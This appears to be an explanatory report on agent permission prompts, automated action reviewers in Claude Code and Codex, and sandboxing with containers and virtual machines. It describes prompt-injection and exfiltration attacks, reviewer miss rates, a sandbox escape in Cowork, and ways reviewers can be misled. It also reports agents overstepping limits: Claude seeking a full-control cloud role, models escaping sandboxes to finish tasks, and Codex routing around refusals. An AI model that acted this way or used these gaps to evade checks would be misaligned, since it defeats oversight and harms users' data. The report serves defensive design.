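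Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. People who wrote rules spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, including writing the rules, compared with 142 seconds for people who judged every action. That difference could be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, since people write the rules only once. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, so those with weaker protection had little reason to notice that it was weaker.

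### Narrower permanent permissions

Yan's four categories were too broad for many decisions, and the "always allow" button in a typical agent can grant even broader permission. If a user clicks it for a file-search tool while the agent looks for prices in a sales folder, the agent may later search the user's whole home folder without asking. Wang and colleagues note that such clicks steadily widen an agent's access, and that only two of the 21 products they reviewed offered a way to narrow it again.

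*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that attaches limits to each permanent permission. It classifies each tool call by what data the call reads, how sensitive that data is, where the output goes and what the call changes. At the first search, the user might choose to allow access to only the current file or to the whole sales folder. ConLeash permits later calls within the chosen limits and prompts the user again when a call would exceed them.

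Users can also write absolute prohibitions, such as never sending external recipients files from outside the project folder. A language model translates each prohibition into a formal rule, which a conventional program enforces regardless of what the user has approved elsewhere. The program tracks sensitive data from step to step, so an agent can't get round the rule by compressing a file before emailing it.

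Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They granted a permanent permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls without asking because an earlier choice covered them. It also correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague to translate.

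More use of "always allow" doesn't show that people thought about the limits. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they clicked that option just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. With ConLeash, a careless click may give the agent access to one folder instead of the whole disk.

The best evidence that the limits matter comes from 50 recorded work sessions by six developers. Li and colleagues found that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the user had previously authorised. ConLeash detected 278 of them, while a permanent permission for the whole tool would have allowed all 291. But the researchers set these boundaries themselves, and crossing one isn't necessarily harmful, so the test mainly shows that ConLeash applies its limits consistently. ConLeash would also have interrupted the developers for roughly one call in five.

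Few users can get permissions this precise in a commercial agent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps between the two groups in usability, transparency and user control.

### What practitioners will and won't allow

Software practitioners already apply such limits informally. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of them what made them more or less likely to grant an agent permission. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only access, and over 80% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or had clearly bounded access. About two-thirds were less willing to allow file deletion or any action that didn't fit the task.

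Of the respondents, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights over the machine. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion entirely, perhaps because people can often recover deleted files. One interviewee who was wary of deletion relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes.

When Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of those who answered wanted the agent's work to be bounded, observable or reversible. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent. Actions that were irreversible or visible to other people seemed to make the students demand confirmation, but the tasks differed in too many ways to isolate the cause. High stakes alone did not make them demand it.

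These preferences are self-reported, and 47.7% of the practitioners also said they read permission requests carefully, which doesn't fit well with how people behave in experiments. The preferences still help designers because they describe properties that software can often check, such as whether the action only reads data or stays inside one folder.

Practitioners also described a problem that a choice between only "allow" and "deny" can't solve. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate answers for "don't read this file" and "don't try anything that needs this file". An agent denied access to a password file might reasonably look for a way to finish without the password, but the user may have meant for it not to log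 in at all.

### When a human decision is worth asking for

A prompt is worth its cost when the harm it prevents is worth more than the time it takes:

*q* × *c* × *d* > *t*

Here *q* and *d* are again the probability and damage of a harmful action, now for a single prompt; *c* is the fraction of harmful actions the reader catches, and *t* is the cost of the reader's time. For a developer who costs $60 an hour, spending 33.2 seconds on a consequence prompt costs about 55 cents. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the reader catches 75.8% of harmful actions, as in the study, the prompt is worth its cost only when a harmful action would do more than about $730 of damage. If the reader catches only 5%, as testers did late in a session, the threshold rises to about $11,000.

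Asking less often improves both *q* and *c*. Suppose the host allows clearly safe actions and asks only about doubtful ones, and one in ten of those is harmful. With the same 75.8% catch rate, the threshold falls to about $7. The reader is also more likely to sustain that rate over a few prompts than over a hundred.

*d* is lower when an action can be undone. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an agent cleaning up a downloads folder. The agent can move an image to the trash without discussion, since the user can restore it for 30 days, but might need to discuss deleting it permanently.

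Designers can make more actions reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them at the end. While the agent works, the system prompts the user only about access to sensitive locations, because a leak can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 user responses per task with this system and 0.9 without it. A script answered the prompts, so the test doesn't show how carefully people would read the final list of changes. Reversibility also has limits, because 40% of the damage reports that covered recovery described at least some permanent loss.

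*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing that sorts actions in much this way. By default, its agents read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the home folder, because a change there could alter their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

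Operators should not rely only on the agent's own model to decide when to ask for approval. Pochampally gave ten models scenarios in which they could act or check with the user, and every model asked less often when it carried out the task than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. People also disagree about these cases, and three annotators were unanimous on only 79 of 156 scenarios. Three of the models followed explicit rules almost perfectly, so an operator who wants a person to approve payments should state that as a rule and have the host enforce it.

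Reviewing the first payment to a supplier is a good use of a person's attention because such payments are rare, the money may be hard to recover, and the owner probably knows whether the firm ordered anything from that supplier. The prompt can show everything the owner needs: the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice.

Software builds are poorly suited to human approval. Developers may run dozens in a day, and any of them could execute hidden code that steals a password, causing serious damage that can't be undone. But a developer can't see that code in the approval prompt, so approving each build adds little protection. The operator has to limit what the build can reach before it runs.

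## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

A model can review every command an agent proposes without tiring. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic found that its automated reviewer blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had run, while the testers got worse. A model can also read a long script in seconds, while few people would read one carefully dozens of times a day. It can still misjudge what it reads, but it fails in different ways from a tired person.

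### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and push the fix to the team's repository, the shared store of the project's code. In auto mode, each tool call passes through up to four steps, which Anthropic describes:

1. Calls to a fixed list of safe tools run at once. These tools can't change anything, so the agent can read the test and search the code freely. The user's own "always allow" rules also apply here, except that auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one allowing every Python command.
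2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the developer can inspect them later through version control. The agent corrects the faulty line.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. The filter is a language model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The commands that run the test and push the fix go here, and most such calls pass.
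4. If the filter flags a call, the model looks at the same information again and reasons through it before deciding. If it still objects, the host refuses the call.

The reviewer applies a written policy with more than 20 rules that block actions such as mass deletion, turning off logs, sending internal data outside and pushing changes straight to a project's main branch. A few exceptions allow routine work, such as pushing to the branch the agent is working on. By default, the policy treats only the current repository as trusted, so a company has to add its own servers and storage.

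Under the policy, the reviewer must also judge a command by what it would do, not how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer assesses the script's contents. The reviewer then decides whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission to change things. Anthropic reports an internal case in which someone asked for read-only access to billing records and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt because the role went far beyond the request.

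### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The host removes everything else the agent wrote and all tool results.

The agent's own words could mislead the reviewer, for example if the agent wrote that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that the files were definitely its own. Tool results are risky because they can contain injected instructions. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to some address "for validation", the reviewer doesn't see that instruction. It sees only that the agent proposes to send passwords to an outside address, even though the user never asked for this.

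Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, but the reviewer then did worse on a set of real overeager actions, perhaps because the longer transcript was harder to follow and included the agent's framing. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In the chosen arrangement, the reviewer doesn't see tool results, so if the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked that name up or invented it.

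The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate scanner checks them first. When a result looks like a prompt injection attempt, the scanner adds a warning for the agent to treat the text with suspicion and return to the user's request.

Auto mode also reviews work that one agent hands to another. The second agent receives its instructions as though a user had written them, so an unauthorised task would look authorised to a reviewer that saw only the second agent. The reviewer therefore checks the task at the handover and can refuse it. When the second agent reports back, the reviewer checks all of that agent's actions, but only issues a warning if it finds a problem.

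After a refusal, the host tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer method without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the host goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If the agent is running unattended, the host ends the process instead.

### What the second look costs

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together. It tested them on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data, many of them disguised. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

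| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 | 850 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| Overeager actions missed, of 52 | about 3 (6.6%) | 9 (17%) |
| Exfiltration attempts missed, of 1,000 | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

The second look lets through 810 of the 850 harmless calls the filter would have blocked. It also lets through 39 of the 982 exfiltration attempts the filter had caught, and about six of the 49 overeager actions.

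Attacks make up a far smaller share of real work than of these test sets. Suppose that a company's agents make 10,000 harmless calls and 10 attempts at exfiltration. The second look would avoid 810 mistaken refusals and let through an average of 0.39 more attempts, or one for about every 2,100 mistaken refusals avoided. If each mistaken refusal costs 10 cents in lost time, the company saves roughly $210 for each additional leak, which looks like a very bad trade if its data is valuable.

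Harmless work would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 calls on average with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. The user would then be back to answering prompts. Some people would also switch off a reviewer that interrupted them every few hours.

Even with both stages in this example, the system would refuse 40 harmless calls and about nine real attempts, so most refusals would be mistakes. This is tolerable only because the agent normally needs just one retry after a refusal.

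Anthropic reports a 17% miss rate on overeager actions, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. The reviewer sometimes accepted such a phrase as permission, or treated an earlier approval as covering a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

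### What changed by August

Anthropic later began telling the reviewer whether the destination of a push is public or private, and what unsaved work a command could discard. It also added rules against sending code or secrets to outside parties, which apply even when the user asks for the transfer. A user who still wants the transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Some of these changes came from a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

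On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 78. So the improvement extended beyond the examples that Apollo had shared. Apollo built these attacks to find weaknesses, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% figure can't be used as an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. It also doesn't show an improvement on the 17%, because the tests were different.

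In sessions from real use that a safety system had flagged, serious unrequested harm was less common under auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%), and this held at every severity level Anthropic tested. Neither figure is a rate for all sessions, and the comparison could mislead if the system tends to flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews far fewer actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without network access. Nobody reviews what it does there. To act outside the sandbox, for instance to download something, Codex has to request permission, and under Auto-review a second agent answers the request instead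 of the user. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, this changes who reviews the request but does not itself give Codex more permissions.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 720 needed permission, and under manual approval each would have stopped the work until the user answered.
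- The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Three stops in place of 720 is a 240-fold drop, and across OpenAI's internal use the researchers put it at roughly 200-fold.

The reviewer in Codex sees more than the one in auto mode. It gets the messages that the agent showed the user and the relevant tool results, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It doesn't see the agent's private reasoning. With this material, the reviewer could check where the name of a job came from, but it could also be exposed to text that an attacker planted in a tool result. In Anthropic's test, the extra material made its reviewer worse at judging overeager actions. That supports using the shorter transcript, though the result may not carry over to a different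 reviewer such as OpenAI's.

Refusals work much as they do in Claude Code. OpenAI ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after 10 within the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused. The reviewer then reviews the retry, taking that approval into account, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of block.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer in four ways:

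| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% refused |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a set of recorded agent runs | at least one action refused in 96.1% of runs |

The 99.1% figure measures agreement with users, and the same researchers argue that users approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of the reviewer's refusals were probably right and some of its approvals may have repeated a user's mistake. The 99.3% figure falls to 90.2% when the injections include destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers say the reviewer mostly allowed these because it judged the damage too slight to matter, and that they often agreed with it. In MonitoringBench, a run counts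 as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, even if some harm had already been done by then.

OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of overeager actions in synthetic cases, while Anthropic's auto mode missed 17% in cases collected from real sessions. Because the test cases differ, these rates don't show that Auto-review is the better judge.

Auto-review and auto mode differ more in how they treat actions that nobody reviews. Auto-review doesn't check the 93% of actions that stay inside the sandbox, so its protection depends on where the operator sets the sandbox's boundary. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written rules letting any Python command run outside the sandbox. Auto mode suspends such rules, whereas OpenAI advises users to keep them narrow, because broad ones "often erase the very boundary" that the reviewer guards. However,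 a shell command that auto mode wrongly allows runs with the user's full rights unless the user has also set up a sandbox.

### The comparison from July 2026

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two products directly. The testers used the versions available on 17 July. In each of 72 scenarios, an attacker had planted instructions in content that the agent would read. The testers ran each scenario 10 times, for 720 attempts against each model and mode. An attempt counted as successful if the agent did something irreversible, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand.

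None of the attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

Even with the reviewers switched off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%), and the Auto-review setting cut that rate by more than two-thirds. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these Claude models resisted this set of attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it provides very little evidence about which reviewer is better. Anthropic itself describes the results as a measurement of the underlying model, partly because the testers connected both products to a browser through their own software and left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension.

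The Codex figure is also out of date. Anthropic noted on 7 August that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results. Daniel Vaughan's *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) records a Codex release on 5 August with "safer automatic-review defaults for cyber-capable models". This may be the same update.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, if the attempts were independent. If the 10 repeats of each scenario tend to turn out alike, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts, and the result is consistent with a rate of up to about 4%.

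The larger uncertainty is about attacks unlike those in the test. The testers had optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against the models or the reviewer they were testing. In August the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an attack aimed specifically at Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded 60–80% of the time in a small number of trials. Results from one attack don't show how often attacks succeed in general, but they do show that the 0% result doesn't mean immunity.

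### How well the models resist injection

The reviewer is needed only when an injection has already changed what the agent does, so the model's own resistance to injections matters as much as the reviewer's accuracy. Developers report this resistance in system cards, the documents where they publish a new model's test results.

Anthropic's models quickly became more resistant to prompt injection during 2026. VentureBeat, citing the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8, reports that 31.5% of attack attempts through a web browser succeeded without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test from Gray Swan, attackers who could make 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

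Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that it is much less likely than recent models to overstep the limits it is given. But in tests without the safeguards used in production, the model refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A model can therefore become more resistant to prompt injection while also becoming more willing to carry out harmful requests from its user.

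OpenAI's published figures are harder to compare with these. VentureBeat reports that the April system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connected services, 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly in chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content, as most attacks on an agent would.

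All of these rates depend on who is attacking. OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human testers on the same scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1. The human testers found a working attack in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. A model that looks safe after human testing may therefore still be vulnerable to a better attacker.

### Why a low miss rate is not a boundary

An attacker may need only one leak, and can plant the same instructions where many agents will read them. Suppose a poisoned web page gets an agent to propose a leak in 2% of sessions, and the reviewer misses 5.7% of those proposals. The chance of a leak in each session is 0.02 × 0.057, or about 0.11%. If agents read the page in 100,000 sessions, about 114 of those sessions will leak data.

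Repeated attempts on a single target also help the attacker, though less than they would if each attempt were independent. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt at injecting Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some targets evidently resisted many attempts while others failed early. With safeguards on, the success rate over 200 attempts was still 57.1%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a rate measured in one setting may not predict the rate in another.

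The limit of three consecutive refusals reduces the number of tries within a session. It doesn't stop an attack that succeeds on the first try, and it doesn't limit tries in other sessions.

Auto mode also has little evidence of an attack when the user passes on a malicious instruction, as in the phishing exercise, because the action matches the user's request. Auto-review is vulnerable to the same problem, since it approves some risky actions because the user explicitly requested them.

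Auto mode's newer rules against sending out secrets help here, because they apply whatever the user has said. The model still has to recognise when a command would send out a secret, and it can get this wrong. Such rules also block people who have a good reason for the transfer, so a company can't extend them to every action that might do harm.

Both companies acknowledge these limits. Trębacz and colleagues found in testing that Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense for rare, important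 changes, but for the thousands of ordinary commands in between, the damage from a harmful command the reviewer misses depends on what the agent can access.

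## Isolating the agent from files and the host machine

To open a file, a program sends a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel opens the file if the user running the program has permission. An agent's commands normally run with the user's own rights, so if the user can delete a firm's account files, the agent can too. An operator can isolate the agent by giving the kernel stricter rules for the agent's commands, or by having a different kernel handle their system calls.

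The host could instead check the text of each command, but as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains, it can't see or control what happens after a command passes control to another program. If the host blocks a deletion command but allows Python, the agent can write a Python script that deletes the same files. The kernel receives the deletion request either way, so one rule there covers both. An agent may look for such a workaround even when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

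### Operating-system rules on a process

macOS includes Seatbelt, a framework that limits what a process (a running program) may do. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap starts a command with its own view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only. Claude Code and Codex use both. If a sandboxed command starts another program, that program inherits the same limits.

Suppose an attacker has altered a script that the accounts agent runs directly on the owner's computer. Under the default settings of Claude Code's sandbox, the script can read the tax returns in another folder but can't change them, and it doesn't have unrestricted internet access. Anthropic warns that these settings also let commands read files that hold credentials, so users have to list the ones they want to hide. By default, Codex can also read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in the workspace, the folder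 where the user started it.

Sandboxed commands still use the host computer's kernel, so a script that exploits a flaw in that kernel could take over the whole machine. NVIDIA notes that ordinary Docker containers have the same weakness.

Some files inside the workspace need protection too. Claude Code loads settings from the project folder, and a command that edited them could give itself more permissions or add a program that later runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox blocks writes to these files, and users can't exempt individual files without turning off file isolation altogether.

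Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox unless the user has configured it to stop instead. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

### Codex on Windows

Windows has no direct equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. In September 2025, Codex users on Windows had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or give the agent full access. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why OpenAI rejected three existing tools:

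- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need, while a coding agent may run almost any program.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, but Codex needed the user's actual files and tools. It also isn't available on Home editions of Windows.
- Integrity labels would have required OpenAI to mark the workspace as low-trust, and every other low-trust program on the computer could then have written to it.

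OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox for Codex from more basic parts. During setup, Codex creates a security identity that belongs to no real user and gives it permission to write to the workspace. Windows then checks that the account running the command has permission for each write, and that at least one identity on a short list, which includes the new one, has it too. In the first version, commands ran under the user's own account, so a write to the user's photo folder would normally pass the first check and fail the second.

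The first version of OpenAI's Windows sandbox for Codex restricted network access only by setting configuration values that sent common tools' traffic to a dead address. A program could ignore those values and connect directly. Windows Firewall could block such connections, but OpenAI couldn't write a rule that matched the sandbox's special identity. So Codex now creates separate Windows accounts to run the agent's commands, and the firewall blocks network access for one of them.

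This made the sandbox stronger but harder to install. Setup now requires administrator rights, and Codex has to give the new accounts permission to read many of the user's folders, which can be slow. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows. Windows users can run it in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, or in a container or virtual machine.

### Containers and virtual machines

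A container gives a program its own file system and its own list of running processes, so the program appears to have a machine to itself. In an ordinary container, the program's system calls still go to the host's kernel.

gVisor, an open-source system, puts a substitute kernel in between. This component, called the Sentry, answers the container's system calls, while the host treats the Sentry as an ordinary program that may make only a limited set of calls of its own. A malicious program therefore can't attack the host's kernel directly. Under gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, a flaw in the Sentry alone doesn't count as an escape, because the attacker would still have to break through a second layer to reach the host.

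A virtual machine simulates a whole computer, with its own operating system, including the kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine, known as the guest, and separates it from the host. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls only the guest, and needs a flaw in the hypervisor or some other opening to reach the host. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. NVIDIA ranks gVisor's separation between that of an ordinary container and that of a virtual machine.

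| Boundary | What a command sees | What it shares with the host | What a failure could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process | The real machine, with some actions refused | The kernel and the file system | Everything on the machine |
| Container with gVisor | A separate file system and a substitute kernel | The host's kernel, which only gVisor calls | The host and its other containers, usually after several flaws in a row |
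| Virtual machine | What looks like another computer | The hypervisor, the hardware and any shared folders | The host, through a hypervisor flaw or a badly shared folder |

### Three products with different boundaries

Anthropic has deployed all three kinds of boundary. Its chat product, claude.ai, writes and runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The agent can't open the owner's accounts folder, and because each session's files are temporary, it can't return to the same workspace the next day. If the container fails, the user's computer is not at risk, so Anthropic's main concern is protecting its own servers and keeping customers' data separate.

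Claude Code needs the developer's own files and tools, so its sandbox applies operating-system rules on the developer's machine. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, this sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

Anthropic hasn't explained how it measured this, and the figure measures interruptions, not harm. Still, fewer prompts could make careful reading more practical. Suppose again that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, and that every dangerous action needs to leave the sandbox. Only 160 of the 1,000 prompts would remain, and reading them to find the dangerous one would take 80 minutes instead of a little over eight hours. But some dangerous actions don't need to leave the sandbox. A command that wipes out a day's unsaved work in the project folder could now run without a prompt.

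Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to understand shell commands. The first version ran inside a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chose a workspace folder, and Anthropic designed the virtual machine to access only that folder and Claude's settings folder. The user's stored credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code with its sandbox on | Cowork on the user's computer |
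|---|---|---|---|
| Files that code can change | Temporary files on a server | The working folder and any others the user adds | Folders the user attaches |
| Start-up cost | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a virtual machine |
| Commands the user has to judge | None | Those that need to leave the sandbox | None |

Claude Code's sandboxed commands can change only the local workspace, but by default they can read far more. Anthropic describes the tool's blast radius as the local workspace, which accounts only for what the commands can change.

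Cowork's virtual machine also shared more than intended. In July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the company Accomplish AI showed that someone who took full control of the guest could reach the whole Mac through a shared file connection. The attack didn't require a flaw in Apple's hypervisor. A separate report that month concerned Cowork on Windows. Anthropic responded that the attacker would already need to be running code on the host, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026).

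Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* says this change partly mitigates the Mac problem, since local sessions remained exposed unless users tightened their settings. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that each cloud session gets its own temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and only existing desktop installations still have local sessions. In a cloud session, the agent's code doesn't run on the user's machine, but Anthropic's servers process any local files the agent opens. The agent can't reach those files when the desktop app is offline.

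### Choosing which files to mount

Mounting a folder makes it appear inside the virtual machine. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The owner of the accounts could mount the bank statements as read-only and provide a second folder for the summary. A hidden instruction in an invoice might still lead the agent to write a false summary, but the agent couldn't alter the statements.

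The no-delete mode protects against a narrower kind of accident, such as an agent removing last year's invoices while tidying a folder. The agent can still write to the files, though, and replacing a spreadsheet's contents with wrong numbers may do as much harm as deleting it.

Whatever the mode, the software must check whether a requested file is really inside the mounted folder. Symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that point to a location elsewhere, make this harder. Suppose the owner allows `/work/accounts`, which contains a link called `archive` that points to `/home/owner/private`. If the agent asks for `/work/accounts/archive/passwords.txt`, the path appears to be inside the allowed folder but leads to `/home/owner/private/passwords.txt`.

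If the software checks the path before following the link, the request passes because the path begins with `/work/accounts`. The operating system then follows the link and opens the private file. If the software follows the link first, it gets `/home/owner/private/passwords.txt`, which is outside the permitted folder, and refuses the request. For this reason, Anthropic says the software must resolve links before it validates a path.

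Companies can also decide which folders employees may attach. Otherwise an employee in a hurry could attach the whole home folder, and the virtual machine would protect very little.

### Where the control loop runs

In the first version of Cowork, the control loop, which sends prompts to the model and carries out its tool calls, ran inside the virtual machine with everything else. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't respond, even to help the user find the problem.

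Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside it. If the virtual machine fails, Claude can still talk to the user, read files and fetch web pages, but shell commands return a message that the workspace is unavailable.

Local Cowork's own file tools now run on the user's computer, where Anthropic's software has to enforce the folder limits. According to Anthropic, the change made little difference to security because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. That is a good argument for code, but a mistake in the software that enforces the folder limits could expose files that a virtual machine would have kept out of reach.

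Anthropic's experience suggests caution about this kind of change. It reports that hypervisors and gVisor have been dependable across its products, while a network filter it wrote itself failed. Established components have been through years of attacks and repairs, unlike a company's new software.

### Who may grant an exception

In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again without restrictions. The user decides whether to allow this in manual mode, and the automated reviewer does in auto mode. If the user has turned off permission checks, the command runs without approval.

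An earlier permission rule can also let a command run outside the sandbox. If a developer has told Claude Code always to allow a certain download tool, that rule also lets Claude Code retry the tool outside the sandbox without a prompt.

The original Cowork design had no component that could grant an exception, so neither a tired user nor a persuasive injected instruction could get a command to run outside the isolated environment. Legitimate tasks could also get stuck. If the agent needed a file from another folder, the user had to attach that folder.

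Claude Code users can move closer to this arrangement with a strict mode that disables unsandboxed retries. Commands the user has excluded still run outside the sandbox. Excluding a script in the project folder can undermine the sandbox, because the agent can rewrite that script and then run it with the user's full permissions.

NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, recommends that companies block access to their most sensitive files with a rule that no approval can override. For other exceptions, the user should approve each use, and the software should never save the approval. A developer might have a good reason to let the agent edit a shell startup file once, but a saved approval would let an attacker add code to the same file later. Asking every time means repeated prompts again, so the approach works best when few tasks need exceptions.

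### Tool servers outside the boundary

Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools to a model. A local MCP server is a program on the user's computer that carries out the agent's requests, such as searching a database.

Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers outside the virtual machine. Inside it, they were harder to audit, sometimes broke when the virtual machine was updated, and couldn't work with some programs on the host, such as a local database. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers either, and they run with the user's full access.

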